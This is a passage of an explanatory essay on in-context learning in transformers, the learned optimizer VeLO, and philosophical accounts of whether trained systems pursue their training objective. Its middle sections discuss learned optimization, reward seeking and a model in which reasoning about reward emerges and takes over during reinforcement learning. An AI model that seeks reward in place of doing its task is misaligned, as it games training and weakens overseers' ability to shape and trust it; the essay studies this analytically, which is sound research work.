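# In-context learning in transformers: a learned learner with a world model, and whether it pursues anything

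## How training can produce a second learner inside a network

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to get better at a task using information in its input, without changing its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the best-known example. A user types a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, and the model completes it. The ability drew wide attention in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 and most of its successors are transformers, a network design from 2017.

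Training is a learning process that sets a network's weights, and the resulting network also learns, by a procedure that no programmer wrote. This raises the technical question of what that procedure is. It also raises the philosophical question of whether the learner aims at the objective that training selected for, or at anything at all.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic, multiplying and adding them using stored numbers called weights. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed.

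Training needs a measure of how bad the outputs are, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.7 if the model gave that token one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. For predicting quantities, the usual loss is the squared error. Legendre first published the method of least squares, which minimizes this loss, and Gauss later justified it, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that adapt to their data.

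Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Take the smallest possible network, with one weight $w$ that turns an input $x$ into the prediction $wx$, and give it $N$ examples with known answers $y$. Each step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The bracket is the error on example $i$. The sum divided by $N$ is the slope of the loss (here half the average squared error), or how fast the loss would grow as $w$ increased. The minus sign moves $w$ in the direction opposite to the slope, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

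Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the weight starts at 0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplied by their inputs, they become −2 and −8, which average −5, so the step is +0.5. The next step takes the weight to 0.875. After twenty steps it is about 1.99, and the network nearly doubles its inputs. Training a large model applies the same rule, with refinements, to billions of weights at once.

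### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a code for the token's position. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then processes these vectors.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as sharing a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back. That result stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

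Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the token itself and of all earlier ones. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. For all tokens together, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

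$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A mask blocks every later token, because otherwise a model in training could copy the token that it has to predict. Several heads run side by side in each layer (eight in the original). After them comes a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. When the last layer has finished, one more matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

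Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It could predict the next token only from the present one, so at best it could store how often one token follows another, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A transformer can use earlier text only through attention.

An attention head computes the share it gives to each token from the prompt, using query and key matrices that stay fixed after training. These shares are usually called "attention weights", but they are different from the weights set by training. Two prompts can therefore make the same frozen network combine its inputs in quite different ways, which leaves room for a learner inside it.

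### Learning from a prompt

The standard illustration, which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, use, is a prompt such as

maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

to which a language model adds "dog". Nobody told the model to translate; the two pairs carry the instruction. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning when the prompt holds several demonstrations (they typically used 10 to 100), one-shot when it holds a single one, and zero-shot when it holds only a description of the task. The weights do not change in any of these settings. Once the prompt is gone, whatever the model got from it is gone too, and the next prompt starts from the same weights.

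A numerical prompt has the same shape. The two examples from above can go into it directly:

1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →

Gradient descent used these pairs to reach an answer near 6 by changing a weight twenty times. An in-context learner, the procedure inside a trained network that learns from the prompt, has to get there in one forward pass without changing any weights. Garg and colleagues study such prompts in the general form $x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$, where $f$ is an unknown function and each $x$ is a list of 20 numbers.

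A large language model has seen French and English many times in training, so the pairs in the first prompt may only indicate which of its existing abilities the user wants. This is called task location. In the second prompt, if $f$ is a function that somebody has just drawn at random, the model has no stored ability to select and has to get the function from the prompt. (Doubling is a poor test for a language model, which has surely seen doubling in training too.) Brown and colleagues saw this ambiguity and deliberately chose terms that cover both cases.

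In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) define the term broadly: any kind of sequence in which earlier material helps to predict later material elicits some in-context learning. Their definition includes following instructions, role-play, and working out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". This breadth is useful for explaining where the ability comes from, but less so for asking whether a network contains a learning algorithm, because resolving a pronoun hardly requires one. The numerical prompts are better suited to that question.

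### Training as selection

Outer training is the process, usually gradient descent, that sets a network's weights. It selects weights that score well on a quantity called the training objective. During a forward pass, the network takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. The loss is normally not among its inputs. The training program computes the loss afterwards, outside the network, and then adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely. This process doesn't require any part of the network to represent the score, let alone aim at it.

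In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's actions, and training adjusts the model's weights according to the score. The score is called "reward", which makes it easy to imagine the model receiving it as a dog receives a biscuit. *models don't get reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this picture because the model never "sees" the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this view, reward shapes the model without giving it any interest in reward.

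Commenters on the LessWrong post raised two qualifications, and both seem right. First, some systems, such as decision transformers, do take the reward as an input. Second, the word "selection" can mislead, because a breeder picks from many dogs while gradient descent changes one network a little at a time. Gradient descent can't reach every set of weights with a low loss, and it tends towards broad regions of fairly low loss that it can reach from its starting point. So an argument that a certain kind of network would score well doesn't show that training would produce one.

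### Two time scales

Meta-learning is training that produces a way of learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) describes it as learning on a slow and a fast time scale, in which slowly changing parameters prepare the system to adapt quickly when the incoming data suddenly change. In a transformer, the slow learning happens during outer training and the fast learning happens within a prompt.

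Garg and colleagues set this up on purpose. For every training prompt they draw a fresh function $f$ and fresh inputs, and the model has to predict each answer from the pairs that precede it. Outer training looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\ell\big(M_{\theta}(P^{i}),\,f(x_{i+1})\big)\right]$$

Here $P^{i}$ is the prompt up to its $i$-th solved pair plus the next input, $M_\theta(P^i)$ is the model's prediction, $\ell$ is the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. The function changes with every prompt, so weights that store any single function do badly on all the others. Training therefore favors a procedure for working out the function from the pairs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) compares in-context learners with ordinary learning algorithms. Both take in a dataset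 and output predictions, but an in-context learner can itself be the solution to an optimization problem over prompts.

The inner learning procedure can differ from the outer one. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), it may have a completely different learning rate or way of updating, or different inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that determine which answer a learner chooses when several fit the data. The paper also notes that a problem can be new to the inner learner but familiar to the outer one. For example, a prompt may involve a function the network has not been trained on, drawn from a family of functions sampled throughout outer training.

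Language models get no such curriculum, since their outer training is mostly next-token prediction on ordinary text that nobody sorts into tasks with fresh functions. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that the ability follows anyway. The training loss is a sum with one term for each position in the text. The lowest value a term can reach is the uncertainty about the next token given all the preceding tokens. If the statistics of the text do not depend on position, this uncertainty cannot rise as the context grows. A model that predicts as well as possible must therefore do at least as well late in a text as early on, and in general better.

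In one of their examples, some training texts are about Harry Potter and others are about Willy Wonka. A good predictor uses a text's opening tokens to tell which kind it is. If the data were flips of a single biased coin, earlier flips would not help predict later ones, so there would be nothing to learn in context. The argument holds for any architecture, but only for prompts that resemble the training data. It shows that predictions improve with context, which is in-context learning in the broad sense of Lampinen and colleagues, but not which procedure improves them. Telling Potter from Wonka is closer to task location than to fitting a new function.

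Yao and colleagues offer a description that fits both time scales. Some context $c$ determines a set of effective parameters $\theta(c)$, and the prediction is $f(x;\theta(c))$. Some methods compute $\theta(c)$ explicitly, by changing the actual parameters. A transformer with a prompt behaves as if its parameters had changed, although they have not. The survey proves that the explicit and implicit versions are mathematically equivalent in one restricted setting, with squared loss, linear prediction and fixed features. This setting is much simpler than a full language model, but the proof shows that learning without changing the weights is not a contradiction.

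### Shaped by an objective, or pursuing one

Outer training can thus produce a learner, and it selects that learner for how well it learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*, if anything. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which people optimized to keep water in a bottle, but which is not itself trying to keep the water in. Evolution selected both plants and humans for reproductive success. Most plants carry out the routines that evolution gave them, while humans have aims, though reproductive success is seldom one of them, and some decide to have no children.

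The same paper points out that once training ends, the training objective affects a network's output only through the weights it left behind. If a trained learner aims at something, that aim must be in what the network computes, and we cannot read it off the training set-up.

A learned optimizer such as VeLO is a network that outputs weight updates for other networks, and outer training selects it for how well those networks end up performing. A large transformer contains an in-context learner, which in small models can match steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Training against a score produced both learners, but VeLO takes in numbers about a training run and has little use for anything else, while a large transformer has learned a great deal about cities, people, chemistry and law. Riechers and colleagues give a reason to expect this knowledge to be more than a collection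 of facts, since a system that has to predict text well benefits from an implicit model of the world that generates it.

A rich model of the world might allow the transformer, unlike VeLO, to pursue things, because a system that doesn't represent the effects of its outputs seems poorly placed to choose outputs for those effects. But the world model might also serve only prediction, as a detailed map improves a route-finder without giving it a destination.

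## Being shaped by an objective and pursuing it: the case of VeLO

VeLO is a cleaner test than a transformer of whether selecting a system for an objective makes the system pursue it, because VeLO has narrow inputs and a single training objective that its designers wrote down. Selection shapes a system when the system has certain properties because they scored well on the training objective. This is different from pursuing an outcome, which means choosing outputs because of how they affect that outcome and changing them when they would no longer bring it about.

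Iron filings move towards a magnet but stop at a sheet of card held in between. A dog that smells its dinner behind a closed door tries another door. Philosophers disagree about what makes the dog different from the filings, and their answers lead to different conclusions about whether machines pursue anything.

### Three accounts of pursuit

Fred Dretske located the difference in an animal's internal states and how they came to cause its behavior. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever, but only while a tone sounds. Some state of the rat's brain occurs whenever the tone does, and so indicates the tone. At first this state does not affect whether the rat presses the lever. The food makes it a cause of pressing, and can do so only because the state indicates the tone, since presses at other times earn nothing. From then on, the rat presses partly because of what the state indicates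 and partly because it is hungry, which is the condition in which food works as a reward. Dretske also thought it mattered that the rat had learned this itself. On his view, an inherited reflex does not amount to acting on a reason, because it reflects what worked for the animal's ancestors.

Others who share this approach also require the system to represent the outcome itself and to use that representation to choose its means. The evidence has to come from inside the system. A researcher would look for a state that carries information about the outcome, alter it, and check whether the behavior changes accordingly. Purposeful-looking behavior is a reason to run this test, but it isn't enough to show that the system meets the requirement.

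In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett examined systems whose behavior people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A chess computer is the usual example. Its opponent could in principle work out the next move from the circuits or the program, but does far better to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that an object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behavior by assuming that it will behave rationally. On this approach, the evidence is successful prediction, whatever is inside the object and whether or not it "really" has desires.

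That standard may be too low, since on Dennett's view we can take this "intentional stance" even towards a thermostat. We can say it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to get there. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A purely physiological description is unlikely to show what these behaviors have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" does, and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat has one trigger and one response, so talking about what it wants adds nothing to a description of the switch.

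Ruth Millikan defined function historically, as the effect that explains why things of a given kind have survived or spread. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is the function. A thing can have a function that it seldom performs, as most sperm never reach an egg. The evidence for a thing's function therefore comes mostly from the history of its kind, not from its present behavior. Millikan didn't think that having a function was enough for having a desire, which also requires an inner representation whose function is to help bring about what it represents.

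### Selected for offspring, pursuing dinner

Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but they mostly seek food, sex, warmth and safety. This gap is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a system's aims from the process that produced it.

*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, uses contraception to illustrate the gap between being shaped by an objective and pursuing it. For most of human history, ascribing a desire for sex to people would have led to many of the same predictions as ascribing a desire for offspring. With reliable contraception, the predictions differ. Couples who use it still have sex, as the desire for sex predicts, so the intentional stance favors sex as the aim, at least for those couples when they use contraception. An account based on representation gives the same answer, because lust responds to things that an animal can see, smell and remember, and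 an animal can't detect the number of its great-grandchildren.

On Millikan's notion of function, by contrast, sexual desire still has the function of producing offspring when a couple uses a condom, because past selection for that effect explains why we have the desire. But the couple isn't trying for a baby, so having a function fixed by past selection can't be sufficient for pursuit. The notion is still useful for saying what a heart or a drive is for.

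The human case refutes the rule that selection for an outcome always produces pursuit of it. It doesn't show that selection usually fails to produce that pursuit, and many people do want children. It also shows that the question is hard to settle in the environment where the selection took place, because pursuing the objective and pursuing its close correlates lead to the same behavior there. The behavior differs only in a new situation.

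*Two notions of a goal* complicates this by arguing that humans learn which states of the world to seek from feedback during their lives, apart from suckling and a few other things they seek from birth. On this view, evolution supplied the reward signals, and those signals taught each person to like ice cream. Two processes therefore stand between reproductive fitness and any given human aim, and the second looks much like reinforcement learning.

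### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

*Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay by Alex Turner that supplied the image of reward chiseling grooves into an agent, makes the parallel argument for machines. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The presses then strengthen the computations for spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, and it has some reason not to, because pressing would reshape it into something that no longer cares about trash.

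Turner rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it should produce agents that seek reward. The same argument would imply that humans seek genetic fitness. Selection for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, and we can't tell these apart from the scores.

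*Two notions of a goal* replies by distinguishing two senses of "goal". A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. The post agrees with Turner that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward itself, so reward is not a target state. But it argues that reward is a success metric, and that the view that reward only shapes habits leaves things unexplained. An animal that goes on learning has to weigh what it already likes against the chance of finding something better, and it needs a common quantity to compare the two. Neuroscientists have found signals in the brain that seem to carry such a "common currency" of value.

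This works well for creatures that never stop learning, but it is much weaker for a network whose weights no longer change. By the post's own account, only the acting is left after a training cut-off. The success metric then belongs to a training program that is no longer running.

Turner's argument blocks an inference, and it leaves open that some training runs do produce reward-seekers. In a note from 2025 he concedes that a language model's earlier training on text may give it thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post with a small mathematical model of this process, sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the chance of such reasoning, the expected reward is

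$$R = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $s_{\text{seek}}$ and $s_{\text{local}}$ are the average rewards with and without it. Suppose reasoning about reward pays a little better at the start and carries over from one environment to another, while local skills don't. Then it takes over once training covers enough different environments, and the rarer it was at first, the more environments that takes. The author warns that the assumptions are crude and untested. The post also reports, though, that reasoning of this kind has emerged in real training runs without anyone asking for it. Whether selection for an objective produces pursuit of it then depends on what the system can represent and on how varied its training was. VeLO's training was about as varied as its designers could make it, and it can represent very little.

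### How VeLO works

An optimizer, in machine learning, is the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights, and plain gradient descent is the simplest. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. People designed both rules. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, put a neural network in place of the rule. In their notation, a network with weights $\phi$ changes at each step by

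$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - U(g^{t}, \ldots;\theta)$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient and $U$ is the learned optimizer, with weights $\theta$ of its own. Two sets of weights are in play. While VeLO trains a network, $\phi$ changes and $\theta$ stays fixed.

Speed shaped the design. An optimizer has to handle every weight of the network that it trains, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, at every step, so whatever it does to each weight must be very cheap. VeLO therefore has two levels. At the upper level, an LSTM (a network that carries a memory from one step to the next) with 512 units looks after each tensor, a block of weights such as one layer's matrix. At the lower level, a tiny feed-forward network, or MLP, with two hidden layers of four units each, works on every single weight. The LSTM never touches the individual weights. It outputs a list of mixing numbers, which blend a bank of ready-made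 tiny networks into one that suits the tensor, and another number, $c_{\text{lr}}$, that scales the step. Metz and colleagues write the resulting change to the weights $p$ of a tensor as

$$\Delta p = 0.001 \cdot d \cdot \exp(0.001\, c_{\text{lr}})\,\lVert p\rVert_2$$

where $d$ is the output of the tiny network and $\lVert p\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the tensor's weights. The LSTMs of different tensors share information through a pooled signal.

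The tiny network sees numbers such as running averages of the weight's gradient. The LSTM sees summaries of four kinds:

- how large and how variable the tensor's gradients have been;
- whether the loss is rising or falling, judged over ten different time spans;
- how far the run has got, as a fraction of the number of steps that the user announced at the start;
- the tensor's rank, that is, whether it is a list, a matrix or something with more dimensions.

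The loss features run from about −1, when the loss is going down, to 1, when it is diverging, and leave out how high the loss is. The progress features are nine numbers of the form $\tanh(10(t/T - s))$, where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps the user announces, and $s$ is one of nine points such as 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. Each switches from −1 to 1 as the run passes its point. Halfway through a run, the feature for 0.4 is 0.76, the one for 0.6 is −0.76, and the one for 0.9 is almost exactly −1. Together they encode how much of the announced run has passed.

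Outer training, called meta-training in this field, adjusted $\theta$ to minimize the training loss at the end of a run, $L(\theta) = \ell_N(\phi^N)$. Earlier learned optimizers had mostly been trained for a low average loss throughout the run. Metz and colleagues found that training for the final loss made it lower, but that the loss could stall during the run and, in extreme cases, rise for part of it.

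They updated $\theta$ with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to $\theta$, runs an entire training with each altered version, and moves $\theta$ in the directions that led to lower final losses. The method is slow, but ordinary gradients often make meta-training unstable because the final loss is so sensitive to small changes in $\theta$. The tasks were small training problems with randomly chosen network types, datasets and sizes, including image classifiers, transformers and other learned optimizers. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

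### The claims, a re-evaluation and a successor

The main results come from VeLOdrome, a set of 83 fairly small tasks. Speed was measured by the number of steps that Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates for each task, needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a strong variant of Adam. However, VeLO's own arithmetic takes about 46 times as long per weight as that of plain gradient descent, so its advantage is smaller in training time than in steps.

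*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO was not consistently better. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on a graph-network task (0.0153, against 0.0165 for Adam), but its loss on image classification was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047). It also didn't reach set performance targets faster. Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO matched or beat a tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons workloads. Rezk and colleagues attributed the difference to that comparison using only Adam, and to VeLOdrome's resemblance to the meta-training tasks. Four workloads are not many, but the other optimizers were untuned, which should have helped VeLO, so these results weaken the claim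 of a general speed-up.

More relevant here, Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO needs tuning, although Metz and colleagues had advertised it as needing none. The user has to specify the number of training steps, and this number has to be tuned for each problem. On an advertising dataset, VeLO reached the training target in time when the number was set to 75% of the full allowance, but not when it was set to 100%. On the graph-network task, the full number worked, while the shorter one made VeLO descend too greedily and settle at a poor loss.

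By 2026 the field had moved away from VeLO's design. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involve classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training, and outperformed VeLO on it. Moudgil and colleagues say VeLO's advantages did not extend beyond about 600 million parameters. Celo2 does better partly because it learns less. It rescales the output of a small MLP to a standard size and leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. An earlier version that also learned the schedule had failed to generalize to large tasks.

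Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that learned optimizers still often trail the best hand-designed ones. Their version of Celo2, trained with a new meta-training method, beat a well-tuned AdamW (a variant of Adam) on every task they tried. It also beat Muon, a strong recent design, on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion.

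### Does VeLO pursue a low final loss?

VeLO fits Dretske's account better than one might expect. Its inputs indicate such things as whether the loss is falling and how much of the run is left, and meta-training connected those inputs to the size of the updates because of what they indicate. Metz and colleagues never programmed a schedule, but they found that VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start and shrink towards the end, with sizes that differ between tensors by up to six orders of magnitude.

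VeLO's outputs also change its later inputs, because each update alters the network that produces the next gradient and loss. The meta-objective scored only the end of this chain, so meta-training could favor an update that raised the loss at one step if it led to a lower loss thousands of steps later. Meta-training therefore rewarded updates for their later effects, much as the food rewarded the rat's presses. An image classifier isn't trained this way, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect the next picture.

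But the rat also gets its dinner, while VeLO never receives the final loss as an input, because that loss exists only after the last update. The loss features it does receive describe a trend, so they look the same for a run stuck at a loss of 5 as for one stuck at 0.05. VeLO also computes a single update at each step without comparing it with others, so it isn't an optimizer under definitions that require search. Its 512 memory units might carry a running estimate of where the loss will end up, but nobody knows, and Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO among the open questions. Unless such an estimate is found, VeLO doesn't count as pursuing its objective on accounts that require a representation of the outcome.

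The intentional stance gives more support to the view that VeLO pursues an objective. If we say that VeLO "wants the lowest loss at step $T$, and believes that $T$ is 10,000", we can predict that it will tolerate a mediocre loss in the middle of a run, and it often does. We can also predict that the loss will fall sharply near the end. When Metz and colleagues trained the same two networks for various lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before each announced end. The ascription also predicts that VeLO will hurry when given fewer steps, as Rezk and colleagues observed. A desire for a low loss at every step would have predicted none of this. The ascription is also much easier to use than the LSTM's weights, which nobody can follow by hand.

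We could instead describe VeLO as following a learned schedule, stretched to fit the announced length, and correcting it when the loss behaves abnormally. This simpler description predicts nearly as much. To tell the two apart we need a case where they predict different things, as contraception did for sex and offspring. Extending a run past its announced end is such a case, because a system that wanted a low loss would use the extra steps to lower it further. When Metz and colleagues let VeLO run on, the loss tended to drift slowly upwards, and across 620 tasks this was the worst of four ways of continuing in 52% of cases. When they raised the announced total to cover the extra steps, VeLO did much better, and one uninterrupted run beat it in only 54% of cases. One could reply that VeLO had a false belief about the deadline and that the researchers corrected it. However, the loss features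 reflected the upward drift throughout, and VeLO didn't recover from it. To me this looks more like a schedule run past its end than an agent with a false belief.

Bennett's unity condition gives a mixed result for VeLO. VeLO updates a small transformer and an image classifier very differently, and "it lowers the final loss" does unite the two cases. But a plain description of the mechanism unites them too, because the same few statistics enter the same network each time and the output is always a change of weights. The animal in Bennett's example, by contrast, has many ways to get food. Describing VeLO as having a goal is a convenient shorthand within the range of its meta-training, and adds little beyond that. Celo2 makes the shorthand look even less important. It is the better optimizer on large models, yet its user supplies the schedule, so it lacks the sense of a deadline that made VeLO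 look purposeful.

Millikan's account supports the firmest conclusion, which is that VeLO has the function of lowering the final training loss. The evidence for this is better than for the function of any organ, because Metz and colleagues published the objective and the code. Evolution strategies even resemble natural selection, since they test altered copies and shift towards whatever did well. The function explains why VeLO has a schedule at all, and why a diverging run is a failure rather than just another thing VeLO does. More exactly, meta-training selected for a low final loss mostly on quick tasks, because it sampled them more often than slow ones and scaled every task's gradient to the same length before averaging. But having a function doesn't show that VeLO pursues anything, since a heart has a function too. Millikan also required an inner representation for a desire, and VeLO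 lacks one.

VeLO could still pursue something other than its objective, as humans do, but the little information it receives counts heavily against this. It receives the same kinds of numbers whether it is training a network to play chess or to read X-rays, and none of them concern chess, patients, or the people who started the run. The user even chooses which loss goes down, by supplying the gradients. Any aim of VeLO's own would have to be about trends, step counts and the sizes of gradients.

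## How a forward pass can carry out gradient descent

Unlike VeLO, which changes the weights of other networks, a transformer that learns from a prompt changes no weights. Yet small transformers trained on regression problems make almost the same predictions as a model fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. This is possible because one step of gradient descent on a linear model is equivalent to a change in the data, which attention layers can make. Von Oswald and colleagues used this equivalence to construct explicit attention weights that carry out the step, then looked for those weights in trained networks.

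### A gradient step as a change to the data

A linear model predicts $Wx$ from a list of numbers $x$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. Its squared loss on $N$ examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

This is the rule from the first section with lists in place of single numbers. (The $T$ turns the column $x_i$ into a row, so that the product has the same shape as $W$.) After the step, the loss is

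$$L(W+\Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2$$

The last expression regroups the terms of the middle one. It keeps the old weights $W$ and subtracts $\Delta W x_i$, the part that the step has accounted for, from each answer $y_i$. The next step can treat the reduced answers as the original data. A procedure can therefore carry out gradient descent without changing $W$, provided it subtracts the right amounts from the answers and adds up the matching amounts for the test input.

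The examples are again 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the initial weight is 0, but the test input is now 3 and the learning rate is 0.2. The average of each error times its input is −5, as in the first section, so the weight rises by 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. In the other form, the weight stays at 0 and the answers fall by 1 and 2, from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The loss is 1.25 in both forms.

A second step on the reduced answers has errors of −1 and −2, so the weight changes by 0.5. This raises the prediction by 1.5, to 4.5. Every further step halves the remaining distance to 6.

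### The same step as attention

In the construction, each token holds an example as a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The test token holds $x_{\text{test}}$ and, if the initial weights are zero, a 0 where the answer would be. The attention is linear, which means that it leaves out the softmax and uses the raw dot products of queries and keys. One head updates token $j$ by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j)$$

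where $P$ is one more learned matrix, applied to the head's output. Von Oswald and colleagues choose the matrices so that a token's key and its query are both just its $x$. The value is the example's current error, $W_0x_i - y_i$, placed in the slot for answers, where $W_0$ stands for the initial weights. $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The answer slot of every token then changes by

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

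Subtracting $\Delta Wx_{\text{test}}$ changes the test token's answer slot from $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$. A final multiplication by −1 then gives the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

In the example the tokens are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). The values are −2 and −4, the keys are 1 and 2, and the test token's query is 3, so the dot products are 3 and 6. The sum is −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30. Multiplied by $\eta/N$ = 0.1 it becomes −3, and the sign flip gives 3, as the weight update did. Stacking the same layer continues the descent:

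| | First example | Second example | Test token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| After three layers | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

The table does not list the fitted weight, which would be 1 and then 1.5. The weight exists only as the ratio of the prediction to the test input.

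This is Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. It drops the softmax and assumes that each example's input and answer already share a token, and that the test token supplies no key or value. Excluding the test token makes no difference in the first layer of the worked example, because its answer slot holds 0. From the second layer on, the slot holds −3, and including the test token would distort the sum.

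The learning rate is part of $P$, so outer training sets it, and every prompt gets the same rate. For the prompt above, a rate of 0.4 would bring the prediction to 6 in one step. For a prompt with inputs twice as large, 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, the same rate would overshoot to a weight of 8 and predict 24. Outer training can at best find the rate with the lowest average loss over the prompts it uses.

### What training finds

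Garg and colleagues had already shown that trained transformers can approximate linear functions well in context. At the same time as von Oswald's group, Akyürek and co-authors showed how several transformer layers, including the feed-forward networks, can carry out one gradient step with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They also found that trained transformers performed as well as models fitted by gradient descent. But equal performance doesn't establish that the two use the same algorithm, and it was unclear whether training produces the transformer weights in Akyürek's construction. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs only one layer, so they could compare its weights with trained ones entry by entry.

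Each task had ten random weights and ten example inputs of ten numbers each, between −1 and 1, with answers computed without noise. Outer training adjusted a single linear attention layer to reduce its squared error on a test input, using 2,048 new tasks at every step. The baseline was one step of gradient descent from zero weights, with the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

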